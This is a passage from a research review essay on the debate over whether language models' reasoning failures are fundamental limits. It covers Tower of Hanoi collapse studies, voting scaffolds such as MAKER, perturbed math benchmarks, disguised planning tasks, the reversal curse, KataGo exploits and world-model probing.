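- The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, although most of the token allowance was still unused.
- Including a solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

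"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim covers a whole class of methods, but its evidence came from five reasoning models of early 2025.

### The rebuttal and Apple's answers

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment's design caused the failures. Lawsen mainly argued that a complete solution for more than six or seven disks would not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. The paper credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing.

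This calculation was wrong because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which makes the length grow with the square of the number of moves. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At about 10 tokens a move, eight disks take 2,550 tokens, and models reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen corrected the paper and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. He also explained that Claude's draft had correctly assumed linear growth, but a human reader had suggested quadratic growth.

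In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop. Someone repeating the test had found an output that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping to save space probably explains some of the short answers, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move early on. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit could matter.

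Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, but models received a score of zero for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, though they described the reason as a change in the structure of the puzzle, and they pointed out that most of the failures began at three pairs anyway.

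He also objected that the instructions for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, while the checking program accepted any valid solution. The instructions in Apple's revised version ask only for a sequence of moves.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. So the models could state the procedure for a puzzle far larger than any they could solve by writing out every move. Shojaee and colleagues fairly object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. Still, if a model can write down the correct procedure, it more likely fails to solve the puzzle because it has trouble carrying the procedure out.

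Unlucky token choices did not cause the collapse on longer puzzles. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and some critics argued that a long answer gives it more opportunities for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, so that it always took the most probable token. It failed completely at eight disks. With the randomness on, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The test does not rule out another kind of error, in which the model computes the wrong probabilities and ranks a wrong token first.

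The finding about supplied procedures is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi procedure generates the moves directly, while the Checker Jumping procedure searches for them by trying possible moves one after another and backing out of dead ends. Following that search by hand can take far more steps than the solution itself, so a model that gets no benefit from the procedure has not necessarily failed at following instructions.

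### What a constant error rate looks like

A sudden collapse does not by itself show that a model stops reasoning at some threshold. If a model makes every move with the same accuracy, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a perfect solution is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
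|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi falls from over half with six disks to almost zero with nine, which is roughly what Apple found. The drop looks abrupt because each added disk about doubles the number of moves.

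A constant error rate could also explain some of the apparent inconsistency. If each move has a 99% chance of being correct, about 37% of attempts get past move 100 and about 40% fail by move 50, so a single ten-disk attempt could easily outlast a single twelve-disk one. But averages over many attempts should not differ that way. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong so early in River Crossing.

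### Solving the puzzle in pieces

Shorter requests should help if the model fails because it has to write a long answer in one go. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They also had two copies of the model solve the puzzle in conversation. This worked worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

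Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the output limit was not the whole problem and that the models also struggle with complex positions. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Dividing an answer into pieces does not correct mistakes, so all 255 moves still have to be right. By the table above, a constant 1% error rate would be enough to produce the failure at eight disks.

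In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), software handled more of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for the model. It tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without long reasoning, still began failing on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. At eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position often repeated the moves it had made from there before, although it could see its full move history.

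Since the software blocked illegal moves, the models failed only by not finding the way to the goal. This is evidence against explaining every failure as a careless slip. Su and colleagues also suggest that what looks like reasoning is the execution of fixed patterns, but they ran each setting only once, with two models, so this is a suggestion at most.

The results on River Crossing were very different once the puzzles had solutions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but the solver has to discover only one short routine.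 No such routine works with a boat for three.

The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a model can write nearly 200 correct moves when they follow a simple pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. Shojaee and colleagues relied on that failure in their reply, but it looks like a shortfall of particular models.

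### Twenty disks without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of thought, inside a scaffold called MAKER. For each move, the scaffold does the following:

1. It gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results. The model sees none of the earlier history.
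2. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the question until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It records the winning move and passes the new position on to the next step.

Step 2 is there because long or malformed answers are often signs of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

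A little algebra shows why voting is so effective. Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k votes ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong move k votes ahead. Since the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. This is true of every such sequence, so the right move wins with odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. The chance that all s steps go right is then

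[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With 99% accuracy per vote, the odds are 99ᵏ to 1. For 20 disks this gives:

| Lead required | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

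A lead of three was enough in practice because GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this. At one error per thousand votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

Voting adds a moderate amount of computation. The lead an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and voting settled most steps after the first three answers. But the method depends on asking for very little at a time. If each request covered many moves, two answers would rarely agree on all of them, and the expected computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

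The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If a wrong move were the model's most likely answer at some position, more votes would make that move more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps had unusually high error rates, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the scaffold kept long and malformed answers, two wrong votes on the same step were also more common than they would be if mistakes were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the repeated errors, which may have been the most important effect of discarding them.

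The researchers supplied the strategy, so this is evidence about carrying out a plan, not finding one. But supplying a procedure made almost no difference in Apple's experiment, so the strategy alone is unlikely to explain MAKER's success. Unlike the two experiments that solved the puzzle in pieces, MAKER uses voting. It also hides the history of earlier moves, which Su and colleagues' set-up did not. Nobody has tested these features separately, but voting must matter a great deal. With one error in a thousand moves, a system using a single vote per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four, but would have no realistic chance with 20 disks.

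### An error curve with two parameters

Multiplying the accuracies of the steps only roughly describes how errors build up within one long answer. Raju and Netrapalli tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. They report that a formula that assumes an independent chance of error at each step fits the results badly. One reason is that a model uses the same slightly wrong settings throughout an answer, so its errors at different points have a common cause.

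They describe the error inside the network as an arrow in a space of q dimensions. Each of its q components is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and the spread of the curve grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The answer contains a mistake if the arrow is longer than a certain threshold. This gives

accuracy = Pr[Z₁² + … + Z_q² < q/(r c²)]

where the Z's are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The parameter q roughly counts the plausible wrong tokens, and r measures how noisy the model is relative to the threshold. (The original formula uses the incomplete gamma function, which also allows q to be a fraction.) Both parameters depend on the model and the prompt.

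For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

With r = 0.0001, a task of length 50 gives 1/(r c²) = 4 and an accuracy of 98%. The table compares this curve with the curve for a constant error rate of about 0.46% per step, chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Two-parameter formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
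| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Under the formula, accuracy is nearly perfect on short tasks but falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a model can look dependable at one length and be wrong most of the time at four times that length.

For very long tasks, accuracy declines more slowly. The arrow has to end inside a ball whose radius is proportional to 1/c, and the chance of landing inside a small ball in q dimensions is proportional to the qth power of the radius. Accuracy therefore falls as c^(−q), so for q = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four. (The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix agrees with this derivation.) A constant error rate would eventually reduce accuracy much faster.

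For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a rule for calculating each move from its number. The models did not need to plan, but their accuracy still collapsed, following the curve. According to the fitted values, accuracy falls to one half at about 40 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the 127 moves needed to complete a seven-disk puzzle.

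The fit supports Raju and Netrapalli's view that accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning causes the collapse, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the mechanism. They fitted both parameters separately for each model and task, and the data fit equally well if the spread grows with the square root of the length.

The formula also failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. The model's accuracy varied so erratically with length that Raju and Netrapalli suspect it was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed procedure and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt, its accuracy fit the formula again. This partly supports Shojaee and colleagues' complaint that models apply their methods inconsistently.

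### Must errors compound?

LeCun has argued that language models cannot be reliable over long answers, because they write one token at a time and their errors must compound exponentially. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no mistake is

(1 − e)ⁿ

Lawsen gives the example of a model that is right on 99.99% of its tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, it would produce a flawless answer less than 37% of the time.

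The algebra is correct, but it assumes that e stays the same, that errors are independent, and that nothing can undo a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli's results suggest that errors within one long answer are not independent. This does little to help the optimist's case, because Raju and Netrapalli's curve can fall faster than the exponential one at the lengths where models start to fail.

Models can also sometimes correct their mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and found that, on puzzles of medium difficulty, it often tried several wrong solutions before reaching a right one. On the largest puzzles, it never recovered from a wrong attempt and often stuck with an early one.

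MAKER is the clearest counterexample, even though it is also the system that LeCun's formula describes best, because each step starts afresh and GPT-4.1 mini's error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. With 99% accuracy per vote and a required lead of four votes, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps, from 99% for a million to only about 35% for a hundred million. But raising the required lead by one vote makes tasks about 99 times as long feasible at the same reliability. Digital communication works on the same principle, using error-correcting codes to restore the bits that are constantly lost.

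Exponential compounding is a real obstacle for a system with a fixed error rate, but it does not establish a fundamental limit on systems that contain language models. Even for a model on its own, the chance of success depends heavily on the error rate per move, e. In the earlier table, cutting e from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle from 8% to 77%. Measurements such as time horizons can show whether models make similar gains on practical work.

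The argument is stronger for tasks where nobody can say what a correct step looks like. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and MAKER counts votes by looking for identical moves. Two good paragraphs of a legal brief would almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can also make mistakes.

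### When a scaffold joins the model

Apple's researchers did not allow the models to use tools. They compare this to a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand, even though software could do it, to find out whether they understand integration. This is a reasonable way to study a model, but the result applies only to models working without tools.

Tools do help with problems of this kind. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tests models on newly generated problems from 44 tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with sizes meant to keep solutions within each model's output limit. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano by about 44%. These averages cover all the tasks, so they do not show how much tools help with the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy also dropped sharply on harder tasks even though the test accounted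 for the output limit, so Lawsen's first objection cannot explain that drop.

Several questions about the Tower of Hanoi now have fairly clear answers. The token limit did not cause the collapse at eight disks. The models of early 2025 could state the procedure but could not carry it out dependably over hundreds of moves. MAKER's scaffold, which divides the task into steps and takes votes, removes that failure even with a small model, as long as someone supplies the strategy. Optimists who cite MAKER as proof that language models reason well over long tasks are therefore crediting the model with the work of the strategy and the scaffold. MAKER also shows that a system with a scaffold can avoid the eight-disk collapse, which pessimists overlook when they still cite the collapse against such systems.

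Apple's experiment, the re-tests, MAKER and the error-curve study all used models from 2025 or slightly earlier, so the figure of about eight disks applies to that generation. Shojaee and colleagues' larger claim was about generalizable reasoning, for which planning matters more than execution. MAKER did no planning, and the models that Su and colleagues tested often got stuck in loops when they had to find a solution themselves. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version that divides a problem into steps by itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be divided only with an infeasible amount of resources.

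## Experiments that alter familiar problems, and attempts at repair

Researchers can keep a problem's logic and change features that should make no difference, such as the names, the numbers, the order of the sentences or an irrelevant detail. A system that solves the problem by a general method should do about equally well on the altered version. If it does much worse, it may have relied on something other than the logic.

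### What a drop can mean

One possible cause is contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

A little algebra shows how large a drop memorisation could cause. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the original questions, and solves any other question of the same kind with probability g. It scores m + (1 − m)g on the originals and g on fresh versions, so the drop is

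m(1 − g)

Memorised answers to a third of the questions (0.06 / 0.18) would explain a fall in score from 88% to 82%. But a model that would score 95% without memorised answers can lose at most five points, even if it has memorised every answer. A small drop therefore shows that a strong model could have done nearly as well without memorised answers, but not that its training data were clean.

A model may also have a sound method but apply it to the wrong facts because of a distracting added detail. Or the new wording may be unclear, so that a careful person would give the "wrong" answer too. Pessimists usually favour the explanation that the model has no general method and relies on a shortcut that happened to work on the original questions. Mitchell describes a network from 2018 that classified skin lesions accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained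 a ruler. In its training data, photographs of malignant lesions often contained one.

Freshly generated problems are the best protection against contamination. The test suite BeyondBench draws each problem from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a model is very unlikely to have seen it before. The model may still have learned a strategy from similar problems, but Srivastava and colleagues count that as genuine learning. This standard is sensible, though it doesn't show whether the strategy would work on an unfamiliar type of problem.

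### New numbers in old questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them.

They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Adding a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes reduces the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces it to $18. In another test, GSM-NoOp, they inserted a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

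| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical new versions, which they think may be due to contamination. They also hypothesised that current LLMs are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data. Their results for the best models don't support this broad claim. New names and numbers made no difference to GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did no worse with two extra conditions than with none.

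Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this left only four of the eight changes significant.

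They then asked the eight models to write a short program so that a computer could do the arithmetic. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For Microsoft's small model phi-2, the gap between old and new questions also disappeared, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic rather than reasoning.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, and many of the drops were no larger than that. For two of the eight models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. So some 2024 models probably relied on familiar questions, but the experiment doesn't show that language models in general do.

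### Irrelevant details

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation. But people usually assume a condition in a question is there for a reason, so a pupil might well subtract the donated loaves. Part of the drop may therefore come from the wording.

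Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to repair the failure by changing the worked examples in the prompt. In one attempt, they supplied eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. In another, they supplied eight different questions whose solutions ignored such clauses. Neither change restored the scores of the models that had done well on ordinary questions, although the first helped some weaker models a great deal.

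They also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. It became slightly better at such questions but worse at questions with two extra conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning in language models. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from one small model and one narrow set of questions.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of an irrelevant clause's meaning from the effects of its length and numbers. Adding length with digit-free filler had no measurable effect on accuracy. When models reasoned step by step, filler containing the same number as the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by about five points, and the clause itself lowered it by about twice as much. Roughly half of the drop caused by the clause therefore came from what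 it seemed to mean.

Newer models are much harder to distract, at least in English. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original questions. With these additions, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini went from 98% to 97% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94% to 95%, while the older GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%. The scores with added sentences give more weight to questions whose text changed more. The added sentences may have been easier to ignore than the clauses used in 2024, because Golsefid kept only those that another language model judged irrelevant.

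In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details to 60 problems in Bangla lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 20%. The problems came from grades 6 to 8, and the researchers wrote the distractions by hand, so the language may not be the only reason for the drop. *DAGGER* (2026) also used Bangla problems. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Reasoning training has therefore reduced this failure but not eliminated it.

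Golsefid also found a related weakness that was no less common in better models. When a question depended on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time, and typically calculated an answer anyway. The prompt told them to return a number, which may have discouraged objections. But under the same prompt, they objected over 90% of the time when a question left out essential information.

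### Planning with the names disguised

Since 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University have tested language models on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also adapted. Their disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The rules are the same, and the disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

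*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports surprisingly slow progress after GPT-3, then a large jump with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The preview version of o1 solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems in the paper's standard set, but only about half of the disguised ones.

One repair is to add a program that checks the model's plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that adding a checker improved o1's results, and that an ordinary language model with a checker can sometimes match o1 at a much lower cost. Any plan that passes the checker is valid, but the success is then partly due to the checker.

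In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains. Some of their Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the test set that earlier studies commonly used. For the disguised version of the tasks, they replaced every name with a random string. Their latest results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

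| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The percentages are more informative than the raw differences because GPT-4.1 solved only 20 tasks before they were disguised. The trend is not perfectly smooth, but GPT-5 kept most of its ability when the tasks were disguised, while GPT-4.1 lost all of it.

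Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it. But familiarity does not seem to be the main reason for its success, because the disguise hurt it no less in those four domains than in the four it never recognised. It solved 7 fewer of 104 tasks in the domains it recognised, and 7 fewer of 141 in the others. Meaningful names still help the model, since it used far more tokens on the disguised tasks.

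*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) supports this result with another disguised problem. Gemini 3 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible both in ordinary Blocksworld and when the researchers presented the problem as a series of changes to a graph.

Models without reasoning training can still do worse when the names in a familiar problem are changed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 27 problems with the usual names and 16 with all of them replaced. This is a fair test of how much that model depends on words. But the paper introduces the test by citing a 2023 finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, which was no longer true by 2026.

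Some of the difficulty now lies in harder tasks. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Conventional planners often need only seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, a failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". They invented people and facts about them, such as a composer and the title of a composition, and trained language models on sentences that always gave the person's name first. The models could complete a sentence that began with the name, but when a question began with the description, they were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one.

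Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The invented facts are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the models were trained on. On the web, by contrast, pages about Tom Cruise that mention his mother far outnumber pages about his mother that mention him.

One explanation is that training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't directly reward the model for making A more probable after B. Larger models had the same problem, as did models trained on several paraphrases of each fact in the same direction. But a model can usually work out the reverse when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in how it stores facts from training rather than in understanding that the relation works both ways.

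Changes to the training data were more successful. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta greatly reduced the failure by training models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact. Another approach is to change how the model predicts words. LLaDA, a 2025 transformer that learns to fill in missing words in any order, completed lines of poetry about as well backwards as forwards. A search tool can also help by putting the fact into the prompt.

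The reversal curse therefore looks like a real limit of models trained to predict the next word from text that states a fact in only one direction. It is an engineering shortfall for transformers in general, though developers may decide that training on reversed text costs too much for what it adds.

### A repair that did not hold

Go programs that learn by playing against themselves have been stronger than the best human players for years. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The opponent won most of its games against KataGo with odd strategies, although amateurs could easily beat it. Researchers tried several repairs. One of them, letting KataGo look further ahead, reduced its losses but didn't end them.

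KataGo had no test answers to memorise, so contamination cannot explain this result. Its skill was real but did not extend to some unusual positions that people judge correctly.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in 2024. They tested a version of KataGo trained on examples of the known attack, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences worked against the old attacks, but all three failed when the researchers trained new opponents against the repaired programs.

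These results are better evidence for a fundamental limit than the original losses, because serious attempts at repair failed. But the repairs had to meet a demanding standard, which was to withstand any opponent that can search for a weakness. The programs still beat human professionals in ordinary play, and three failed defences are too few to show that no defence can work.

### How people cope with altered problems

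People can also do much worse when a problem's content changes but its logic stays the same. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that about three-quarters of their students succeeded when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, but none succeeded when the rule was about letters and numbers. Some psychologists think these are different tasks, because the first involves checking for rule-breakers and the second involves checking whether a statement is true. Still, few would conclude that the students could not reason at all.

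In other experiments, people handled altered problems better than models did. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?", then repeated the test with the alphabet in a shuffled order. People did about as well as before, but the models' scores fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models did badly, and that GPT-4 matched people when it could run code.

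Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil who really understood mathematics would vary less than the models did, but they give no test results from pupils. Without such results for the kiwi questions or for Mystery Blocksworld, nobody knows how much of the models' drop is specific to machines.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that move

A narrow repair and a general improvement should have different effects on problems that developers did not train for. Extra training improved Phi-3.5-mini's performance on one kind of question but worsened it on a harder kind, while the defences for KataGo worked only until someone trained a new opponent. If every repair to a system worked like this, there would always be more possible variants of a problem than repairs. A fundamental limit would then remain plausible even if the system passed every existing test.

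Planning shows the opposite pattern. The loss from disguised names fell from 100% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for GPT-5, and to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on new tasks and partly in domains that the model did not recognise. This suggests that the earlier failure was an engineering shortfall. The main reason for doubt is that developers may have trained their models on disguised planning problems, since Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022 and AI companies rarely disclose their training data. Researchers could check this by inventing a new kind of disguise after a model's release and testing the model before its developer can train on it.

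## Evidence from inside the networks

A test score rarely shows which method a network used, because two networks can give the same answers even if one follows a general rule and the other relies on many shortcuts. Researchers therefore also study activations, the numbers that a network's units compute on the way to an answer. Their findings bear on one of the most common claims about a fundamental limit in 2025 and 2026, that language models have no model of the world.

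### LeCun's argument

At its strongest, LeCun's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to.
2. Predicting the next token works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable.
3. Most of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable in detail. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a roadside tree will move, and a driver doesn't need to.
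4. A system should therefore learn a compressed description of its surroundings and predict how actions change that description. Training it to predict raw data gives it little reason to do so.

His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In a simplified version with actions, training makes this error as small as possible:

‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖²

Here x is the present observation, a is an action and x′ is the next observation. The network E compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, and P predicts the next list. E can omit the leaves because P never has to reproduce them. Designers also have to stop E from giving every observation the same list, which would reduce the error to zero. According to the publication Transformer, a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

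LeCun usually presents his argument as showing a limit on language models, but in June 2026 he made a claim about speed, calling building better ones "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026).

### What would count as a world model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. This definition lets researchers test whether a network's activations encode the state, whether the network uses that information, and whether it relies on the state when it learns a related task.

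Legal moves alone are weak evidence for any of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. The paper proposes a consistency test instead. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both.

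### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means reading a quantity off a network's activations. Suppose a network predicts the turns of taxis in Manhattan, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of where the taxi is. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on many rides and record the activations at one layer, a list h of perhaps 1,600 numbers.
2. They label each recording with the taxi's true position.
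3. They fit a simple formula, such as w·h + b, that turns the recordings into the labels.
4. They test the formula on new rides.

In the 2024 study, a probe of this kind found the taxi's position 99% of the time in one trained network and 10% in an untrained one, so the information came from training. Researchers prefer to use simple formulas as probes because a more powerful probe could calculate the position itself rather than read it from the network.

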